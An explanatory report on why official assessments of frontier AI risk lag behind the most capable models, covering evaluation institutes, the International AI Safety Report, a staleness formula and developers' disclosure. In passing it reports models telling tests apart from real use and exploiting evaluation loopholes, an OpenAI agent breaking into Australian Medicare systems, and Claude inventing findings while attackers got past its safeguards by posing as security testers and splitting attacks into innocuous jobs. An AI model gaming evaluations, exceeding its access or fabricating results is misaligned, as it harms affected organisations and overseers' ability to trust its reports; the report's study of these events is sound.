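# Why Government Assessments of AI Risk Lag Behind the Most Capable Models

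## Which official bodies assess frontier AI, and how they do it

Since 2023, several governments have published assessments of what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can do and what dangers could follow. Ministers, regulators and companies rely on these assessments because few of them can test a model themselves. Developers keep building better models while an assessment is being prepared, so the finished document often describes models that newer ones have already surpassed. How far behind it falls depends a good deal on who wrote it and what evidence they used.

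A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating code or answering scientific questions. A model can be at the frontier before the public can use it. For example, the American developer Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when it announced the model in April 2026, and it chose not to make the model generally available.

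### What a model can do, and what harm results

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if misused or left uncontrolled, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Whether harm results also depends on factors outside the model, such as who can get hold of it, what else they would need, and how well their targets defend themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses the term "risk modelling" for tracing how a capability could lead to harm. Its October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, says that AISI cannot turn test results into risk assessments without this work. The post adds that risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about hostile groups and their methods, which gives a state body an advantage over a university.

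The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which the institute (AISI) estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say for sure whether well-defended networks were at risk. The model failed on another simulation, of industrial control systems, but that result is also hard to interpret because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part and never reached the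 industrial part.

Developers make the same separation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Mythos Preview, reports that the model is more capable than its predecessors in chemistry and biology, but puts the catastrophic risk from already known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". The company bases this estimate on its judgment that its safeguards are sufficient, so a reader who doubts the safeguards could accept the test results and still reject the estimate.

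### Four kinds of official assessment

Official assessments come in four main kinds, and what divides them most is how close their writers get to the model.

The official bodies that assess frontier AI most directly are the evaluation institutes, which are government bodies that test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, who created it as prime minister, gave the reason in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework." AISI picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. It begins with automated tests. Some are sets of questions, while others have the model act as an agent, using software tools to complete a task such as finding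 a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Specialists also probe the model by hand. In the most laborious studies, people attempt a task with and without the model so that researchers can measure its uplift, the help it gives beyond existing tools such as internet search.

These methods differ greatly in speed. In 2024, AISI described a testing scheme that it called an ideal it was still working towards. Under this scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of more manual testing, and a large jump in capability justifies studies lasting several weeks. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a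 model reads and writes) on each attempt at the simulated network, and performance was still rising at that limit, so the published figure is better read as a minimum. AISI does not certify models as safe, because its staff consider the science too young for that.

The American counterpart, long known as CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of adversaries. It recently assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it.

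ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Unpublished tests may still inform government decisions, but nobody outside government can use or check them.

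AISI's findings are used more widely. According to a UK government factsheet, they are used in policy decisions, in daily dealings with AI companies, and with national security partners and foreign counterparts. Some of those counterparts also test AI. The AI Security Institute (2026) names ten members of an international network of institutes that was founded in 2024, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. All of this depends on developers' cooperation, which is voluntary in Britain too. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview but, according to The Next Web's headline *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it did not let AISI test a successor before release.

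An expert synthesis reviews existing research for governments and involves no new tests of models. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments mandated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. The writing team has more than 30 members, most of them from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft, as do companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers decide what goes in. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, so AISI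 helps to run a report that may cite AISI's test results. The report is written for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations.

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up another body to synthesize research on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report partly to avoid duplicating such work. They covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects from the first edition such as bias, privacy and copyright. A drawback of this narrower focus is that findings about the frontier go out of date soonest.

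Security agencies write threat assessments, which focus on attackers. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published one in January 2024 on how AI would change the cyber threat over the following two years. Its analysts combine secret intelligence with industry knowledge and public research, and write for both ministers and the people who defend networks. Because they want to know what criminals and hostile states will do with AI, a model with alarming capabilities that no attacker can obtain matters less to them than a mediocre one in wide use. The agency also issues warnings outside its formal assessments. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote to the *Financial Times* urging organisations to raise their security standards, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*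 (2026).

A foresight paper looks years ahead and needs no access to any model. The British government published several in October 2023 to prepare delegates for the Bletchley summit. In one, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, sketched scenarios for frontier AI in 2030. In a companion document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government discussed the safety policies it had encouraged developers to publish before the summit. Foresight papers can describe abilities that no model yet has, which the other three kinds seldom attempt, but there is little evidence to test their guesses against.

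### The changing names of the institutes

Both institutes have changed names. The British one began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The American one was also announced in November 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, so "AISI" in a 2024 document may mean either. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

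By the autumn of 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page confirms the name, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November inviting comments on draft guidance, also uses the new initials. "SI" comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. The new name does not mean that the center now tests only systems beyond human ability. Work from before the change still carries the older acronym. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a joint test of the model Kimi K3 from July 2026 under "CAISI".

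### From training to a minister's desk

Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow from start to finish, because Anthropic, AISI and the British government each left dated records.

1. Training. Anthropic's staff saw early signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities. They evaluated snapshots of it along the way, including a version without safeguards.
2. Internal use. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use a model widely, to check that it would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.
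3. Outside testing. Anthropic gave the model to external groups, government organisations among them, and drew on their results in its own risk assessment. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, The Star reports. The Next Web dates that access to April, which would leave AISI less than two weeks to test the model and write up the results.
4. Release. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. With most models this is the day that the public gets access.
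5. Drafting. AISI's staff turned their results into a short post on one subject, cyberattacks. They had their own data and no international panel to consult.
6. Publication. The post came out six days after the announcement, on 13 April.
7. The minister's desk. On 15 April the science secretary and the security minister, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise.

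Fifty days passed between the model's first internal use and the ministers' letter, and Anthropic announced the model only after 42 of them. Most of the interval went to steps that Anthropic controlled, so AISI could hardly have published much faster.

Officials also described the finding in slightly different terms as they passed it on. AISI had called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. The ministers wrote that AISI had found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models, in a passage Rowe quotes in *Ministers on AI threats*. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI considered it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for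 cyber", a phrase that appears in City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Each description is defensible given the same test, but an official who read only the ministers' letter might have judged the urgency quite differently from one who read only Ofcom's.

Some assessments follow a different order. An institute may test a model only after its release, and step 5 of an expert synthesis usually can't begin until someone else has completed step 6 of their own assessment.

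### The evidence dilemma

All these bodies face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities rapidly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues respond by setting out what researchers know as concretely as possible and marking the gaps.

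Testing does not remove the difficulty, and it has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Even a sound test mostly provides evidence about capability. In April 2026 ministers knew within days that Mythos Preview could take over an undefended network, but they had no comparable evidence of how much damage such models would do to real companies. They asked boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting. This required little effort and would have been sensible even if the model had turned out to be less dangerous than it looked. The dilemma is much sharper for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as blocking a model's release.

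Some evidence exists well before any official can read it, a delay that the dilemma, put this way, leaves out. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February, the month the second *International AI Safety Report* came out. This framing attributes delay to evidence being slow to appear, which is largely right for real-world harm, since researchers cannot study incidents that have not happened.

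## What it means for an assessment to lag, and how to measure it

Lag is the time between when a model first has a capability and when an official assessment describes it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the lag was 48 days, counted from Anthropic's first internal use to AISI's post. Splitting the total into intervals is useful because different people control each one.

1. Discovery runs from the day the capability exists until the assessors learn of it. It took up most of the 48 days, since AISI apparently got access only in April.
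2. Gathering runs from then until the evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers add no new findings. AISI needed only days for this. The writers of an expert synthesis may hold a result for months while they collect others.
3. Production runs from the cut-off to publication and covers review, editing and approval.
4. Shelf time runs from publication until someone uses the document or a new edition replaces it. Ministers wrote to business leaders two days after AISI's post, but someone may open an annual report eleven months after it came out.

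The lag is the total time spent on discovery, gathering and production. The age of the evidence on the day a reader uses it is the lag plus the shelf time.

Discovery often depends on people outside government. Bengio and colleagues take their figures on how long a task AI can complete from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it lacks the staff to cover every release. It published a figure for Mythos Preview on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's staff got the model, and still had none for GPT-5.5. Any expert synthesis that relies on METR's figures is subject to the same delays.

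### Wrong forecasts, unmeasured harms and slow laws

People often use "lag" for three other problems, which need different remedies.

A forecast can be wrong even when it starts from recent data. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. She started from the longest measurement then available, about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had published less than four weeks earlier. By 5 March METR had put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She had underestimated how much the models would improve after that measurement, and faster publication would not have fixed that.

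Evidence about harms can also be slow for reasons unrelated to assessors. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, points out that people need time to work AI into their jobs, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse data on the effects. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training, according to Bengio and colleagues. An assessment written in those years that finds no measured effect on patients may still be current. It lags only if it leaves out an effect that someone has measured.

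Shelf time ends when lawmakers start drafting a law from an assessment, and any delay after that is due to slow legislation. Suppose a parliament starts drafting a law from a year-old assessment and passes it two years later. The law then rests on three-year-old evidence. A quicker assessment could have removed only the first of those years.

### The staleness formula

How much a reader is missing depends on how fast the capability is changing as well as on the length of the lag. A two-month lag matters little for a capability that hardly changes, but a good deal for one that doubles twice a year.

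The length of task a model can complete is the easiest capability to put into numbers. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and, for most tasks, uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Its 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. These figures describe how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than the human.

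If a capability doubles every *d* months, then *L* months contain *L/d* doublings. So when the evidence is *L* months old,

true level = described level × 2^(*L/d*)

The multiplier 2^(*L/d*) is the staleness factor. A factor of 1 means the description is current, and a factor of 4 means the best model can now handle tasks four times as long as those in the document. Since the intervals add up to *L*, a month saved in discovery reduces the factor as much as a month saved in production.

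The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains every input to the formula. It uses evidence published before December 2025 and appeared on 3 February 2026, about two months after the cut-off. Bengio and colleagues put the best systems' 80% time horizon at 30 minutes and its doubling time at about seven months, so the factor at publication was 2^(2/7), or about 1.2. The series has appeared roughly once a year, so many people will still be relying on this edition in February 2027, when its evidence will be at least 14 months old and the factor will be 2^(14/7), or 4.

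Growth may well be faster than that. The 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, according to the article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. It at least tripled in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months or less. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 8.6 in 14 months.

| Date | Age of the evidence | Factor, doubling every 7 months | Factor, doubling every 4.5 months | Implied 80% time horizon |
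|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, February 2026 | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 37 to 41 minutes |
| Early December 2026 | 12 months | 3.3 | 6.3 | 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 10 minutes |
| A year after publication | 14 months | 4.0 | 8.6 | 2 hours to 4 hours 20 minutes |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters at publication, but after a year it more than doubles the answer. The starting figure is also a little uncertain, since Bengio and colleagues give 25 minutes in one passage and 20 to 30 minutes in another. Going from 25 to 30 minutes would take almost two months at their own rate, about as long as the report spent in production.

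The formula holds up fairly well to uncertainty in the human completion times behind METR's horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too high by the same proportion, the error cancels out, because the staleness factor compares one horizon with another. A 10% change in a seven-month doubling time moves the 14-month factor only to between about 3.5 and 4.7. But the blogger could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

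The amount of progress that a fourfold rise in task length represents also depends on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30. The 2026 report's figure is at the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, so a staleness factor of 4 measured upwards from there represents more progress than the fourfold growth that led up to it.

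The formula does not work for capabilities whose measures cannot double, such as a score of 85% on an exam or the answer to a yes-or-no question. One such question is whether any model can take over a simulated company network from start to finish. In these cases, months of lag are the only sensible measure, and a statement can become false on the day a single model appears.

### Doubling times from different tasks

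Each doubling time is specific to the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it wrote that the work had highlighted the importance of defining which tasks it wants to measure. On AISI's narrow set of cyberattack tasks, the length of task that models can complete has been doubling "every few months", and the pace is increasing. A report's chapter on cyberattacks could therefore go out of date sooner than its chapter on software engineering, even though both have the same cut-off.

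The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Bengio and colleagues get seven months by averaging over about six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months for METR's original chart. Both could be right if growth sped up towards the end. AISI found that letting models use more computing power in a test also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

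The gap is widest between test tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared company data of this kind with METR-style 80% horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years of growth at one doubling every seven months. Anyone who compared a horizon from an official report with a company's internal one could easily mistake a difference in tasks for years of lag, or miss a real lag.

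Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If so, an official statement about everyday research work goes out of date more slowly than one about test tasks, so it is risky to apply a single staleness factor to a whole report.

### Comparison with later measurements

The safest check of the formula uses later measurements from the same organisation. The report by Bengio and colleagues gives the horizon at 50% success as "just over two hours" in one passage and 2.5 hours in another. The lower figure matches METR's 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its chart on 6 August 2025. METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, on 20 February 2026, 17 days after that report came out.

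That is roughly five times as long, whereas the formula gave a factor of only 1.2 at publication. Much of the difference comes from treating the evidence as if it were new at the cut-off. If the two-hour figure comes from GPT-5, it was almost four months old by then, and six and a half months old when the Opus 4.6 result appeared. Over that longer period, two hours would grow to about 4.3 hours with a seven-month doubling time, or 6.2 hours with a 4.5-month one. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the faster projection but not the slower one. However, this is only one model, and METR had changed its set of tasks in between. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would need for them.

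After that, models began to exceed what the test could measure. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, appeared on 20 November. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and it finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. So the 2026 report's figures for software tasks are certainly too low by now, but its more general caution about AI's limits may have held up better.

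### Hard cases

A report can accurately summarize the evidence published by its cut-off date and still be behind the best model on that date. Bengio and colleagues describe existing reviews, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". AISI wrote on 26 November 2025 about tests of a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, so that model existed before the report's cut-off. METR published its horizon of about five hours for the model on 19 December, less than three weeks after the cut-off. By the cut-off, the frontier was already at about twice the level that the report would describe, but no measurement showing this had been published.

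A late report whose forecast comes true is harder to classify, but its lag is just as long, because a forecast does not confirm that any model has reached the predicted level. Bengio and colleagues extend their seven-month trend to 2030, and a reader in February 2027 could use it to turn 30 minutes into two hours. If two hours proved correct, that reader would be well informed despite the lag. Similarly, when a foresight paper describes abilities years early, officials cannot tell which of its guesses have come true until someone tests a model and reports the result.

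Secret briefings complicate the definition most, because the lag then differs between readers. If an evaluation institute briefs ministers in March and publishes in June, a hospital that needs to protect its network waits three months longer than the ministers. This may well happen, since AISI and its American counterpart can both report to officials privately. Outsiders usually don't know when these briefings happen.

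They often don't know when the lag began either. If Anthropic had not disclosed when its staff began using Mythos Preview, they would have counted AISI's lag from the announcement and gotten six days instead of 48. Public documents show only the published lag, which can be shorter than the real lag when a company keeps a model private, and longer than the lag ministers experience when officials brief them privately.

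## Dependence on what developers disclose

Discovery took up most of the 48-day lag for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic controlled nearly all of it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "information asymmetry" for situations like this, where developers have critical information about their AI systems that people outside the company lack. One explanation for why official assessments lag behind the most capable models starts with this asymmetry.

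1. Developers see a new capability before anyone else does.
2. They choose what to publish about it, and when.
3. Officials mostly rely on what developers publish.
4. So official knowledge comes late, and developers have selected it.

The conclusion combines two complaints: officials receive evidence late, which leaves them out of date, and the evidence is selected, which could mislead them even if it arrived the same day.

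### Who sees a capability first

Before a model is released, its developer almost by definition knows more about what it can do than outsiders do. The leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than their public ones, according to Bengio and colleagues. Their staff also know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how it did on internal tests. Outsiders can't get around this by building a comparable model, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

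A developer has its model before anyone else but may not be the first to learn what it can do. Outside groups have sometimes gotten better cyberattack performance from a model than pre-release tests had measured, by building extra software around it. Bengio and colleagues cite the security firm XBOW, which reported doubling GPT-5's hacking performance. In a case like this, the developer's own figure is too low, and the company may not know it. An official who relies on that figure will also underestimate the model, however open the company has been.

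Developers also cannot see what attackers do with open-weight models that they download and run on their own computers. So for misuse, the first premise holds mainly for models that companies run on their own servers.

### What developers choose to publish

Companies usually share little about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but they can also use secrecy to hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. An official who does not know whether a company filtered its data has one less way to judge how dangerous the model might be.

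Companies also report their biological and chemical tests in varying detail and withhold some results. This secrecy may well be right, because a precise account of where a model helps could be useful to someone making a weapon, but it leaves officials relying on the developer's summary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving outside evaluators lasting access to the same model would make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs.

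The law determines how much of this disclosure is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to November 2025, still described most risk management as voluntary. China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting, published safety protocols and whistleblower protection, but these were too new for anyone to know how useful they would be. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A framework sets out how a company plans to manage risks, so officials learn little from it about how the company's newest model behaved in recent tests. The European Union's code of practice calls for the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. At the start of 2026, developers still had wide freedom over how much they disclosed and when.

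### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows how that freedom can delay disclosure. On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model used a public reporting page to make the server run its instructions, without needing an account or password. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government learned of this from a five-paragraph email that OpenAI sent 84 days later, on 10 September, to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.

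Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on press reports and OpenAI's own account. It divides the delay as follows, taking mid-August as 15 August.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | about 58 days | OpenAI had not yet found the activity |
| Mid-August to 10 September | about 26 days | OpenAI investigated before telling anyone in the Australian government |
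| 10 to 11 September | 1 day | The email waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia had read the email but had not told the national cyber agency |
| 15 to 22 September | 7 days | Services Australia had not yet asked OpenAI for details |

During the longest of these periods, OpenAI did not know about the breach. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity and found it. Without that incident, the breach might have stayed unknown for longer. The first premise therefore needs a correction here, because OpenAI had the evidence first but did not recognize it for about eight weeks. Services Australia, which ran the server, had not noticed the breach either. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened only the 26 days after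 OpenAI's discovery.

Those 26 days fit the second premise much better. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before it reported to the agencies in detail, and it accepts that it should have shared its initial findings earlier. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. The people who had to secure the server needed a rough warning more than a complete one, although waiting for a full account is understandable, and official bodies do the same with their own reports.

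Officials then took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. But 84 of the 96 days between the breach and that request had passed before the government heard anything. Some of what OpenAI then told the government was also the company's own judgement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

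### The share of industry sources

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts an asterisk next to every reference it classes as "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. The third premise can therefore be quantified. The industry-affiliated shares below are for the chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks, with each reference counted once.

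| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical risks |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 92 | 81 |
| References with an asterisk | 32 (35%) | 18 (22%) |
| With an asterisk, in the paragraphs on what is new since January 2025 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

"Mostly" is wrong as a description of whole chapters. It is even less accurate for model developers alone, because the asterisk also covers security firms such as CrowdStrike and XBOW. Nine of the 32 marked references in the cyber chapter come from such firms. The other 23, a quarter of all the chapter's references, come from companies that develop models. In the biology chapter, some industry work is unmarked. Google DeepMind's papers on AlphaFold and AlphaMissense, two biological AI tools, have no asterisk, and neither do two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. Including all four would raise the industry share from 22% to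 27%.

By contrast, most of the eight references in the paragraphs on recent developments are from industry, although eight is a small number to draw conclusions from. One would expect this from the first two premises, since independent researchers need time to study a model after they get access to it. They are therefore more likely to have checked older findings.

A count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a crucial piece of evidence. In the cyber chapter, Bengio and colleagues chart the progress of AI systems on four sets of tests, three of which came from researchers outside industry. But they cite only reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the claim that state-linked groups use AI to improve their attacks. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but only the company running it can look through its customers' activity.

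The biology chapter has the lower share of industry sources, yet it depends on developers for some of its most important evidence. Its chart comparing models with human experts on weapons-related tasks uses only documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The only uplift study it cites as finding that models substantially helped people attempting such tasks appeared in an Anthropic system card. Earlier uplift studies, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found little or no effect, but they used small samples and models that are now outdated. Independent researchers have trouble running realistic studies of their own because these could break national security laws or weapons treaties. They can still test models' knowledge, and in one study not marked as an industry source, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

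### The intrusion report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is probably the most important industry source for the cyber chapter. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

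The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of the model. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from scanning a network to attacking it.

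Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, but it did not publish the logs or explain how it weighted different tasks. The percentage depends on that weighting. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people spend 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that takes Claude 1 to 4 hours, and 5 to 20 minutes on one that takes it 2 to 6 hours. Measured by time, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples, while Anthropic puts their share of the whole effort at 10 to 20%. Either Anthropic was measuring something other than time, or people did more in other parts of the campaign. Some cybersecurity critics doubted the 80 to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, but outsiders could not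 check it without the logs.

The direction of any bias is hard to judge. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time, and it disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. But the company also urged security teams to experiment with AI for defence, a use it sells Claude for. It inferred that other companies' models probably showed the same pattern, although it could see only how people used its own.

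Bengio and colleagues attribute the figure to "one AI developer" in the body of the cyber chapter. But in the key points at the start of the chapter, they state as fact that at least one real incident involved semi-autonomous attack capabilities, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. An official who reads only the key points would not learn that this rests on one company's account. The chapter also does not mention that Claude invented results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

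Some officials knew about the campaign by about the end of September, because Anthropic was in contact with authorities during the ten days after it detected the attacks. The company did not tell the public until November, shortly before the cut-off for the 2026 report, which covers evidence published before December. If it had published a month later, the chapter that appeared in February would have lacked its most striking real-world case. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had the cut-off in mind.

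According to the same chapter, no one has reported a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that no such attack had happened. Anthropic, which was at least looking for misuse, took about two months to describe this campaign publicly after detecting it.

### Warnings from the developers themselves

Defenders of the current system can reply that developers know their models best and publish bad news as well as good. In 2025, three developers announced that they could not rule out a serious danger in their own products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests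 would. OpenAI classed GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", its label for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and called this a precaution. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk. All three companies added safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

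These disclosures are strong evidence against the idea that developers' choices about what to disclose always hide danger. Bengio and colleagues point out in their article on the pace of AI progress that the companies could neither prove nor rule out the risk. The companies still acted as if it might exist. Officials also featured the warning prominently in the 2026 report, including it in the list of key developments, executive summary, introduction and biology chapter.

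Even so, the warnings are limited evidence. Each company set its own threshold, ran many of the tests itself and decided how much uncertainty to accept. "We could not rule it out" gives no estimate of how much a model would help, so officials cannot use it to compare two models or to tell whether the danger has grown since the last one. Bengio and colleagues introduce the finding in the biology chapter with five references, all to documents from the same three companies.

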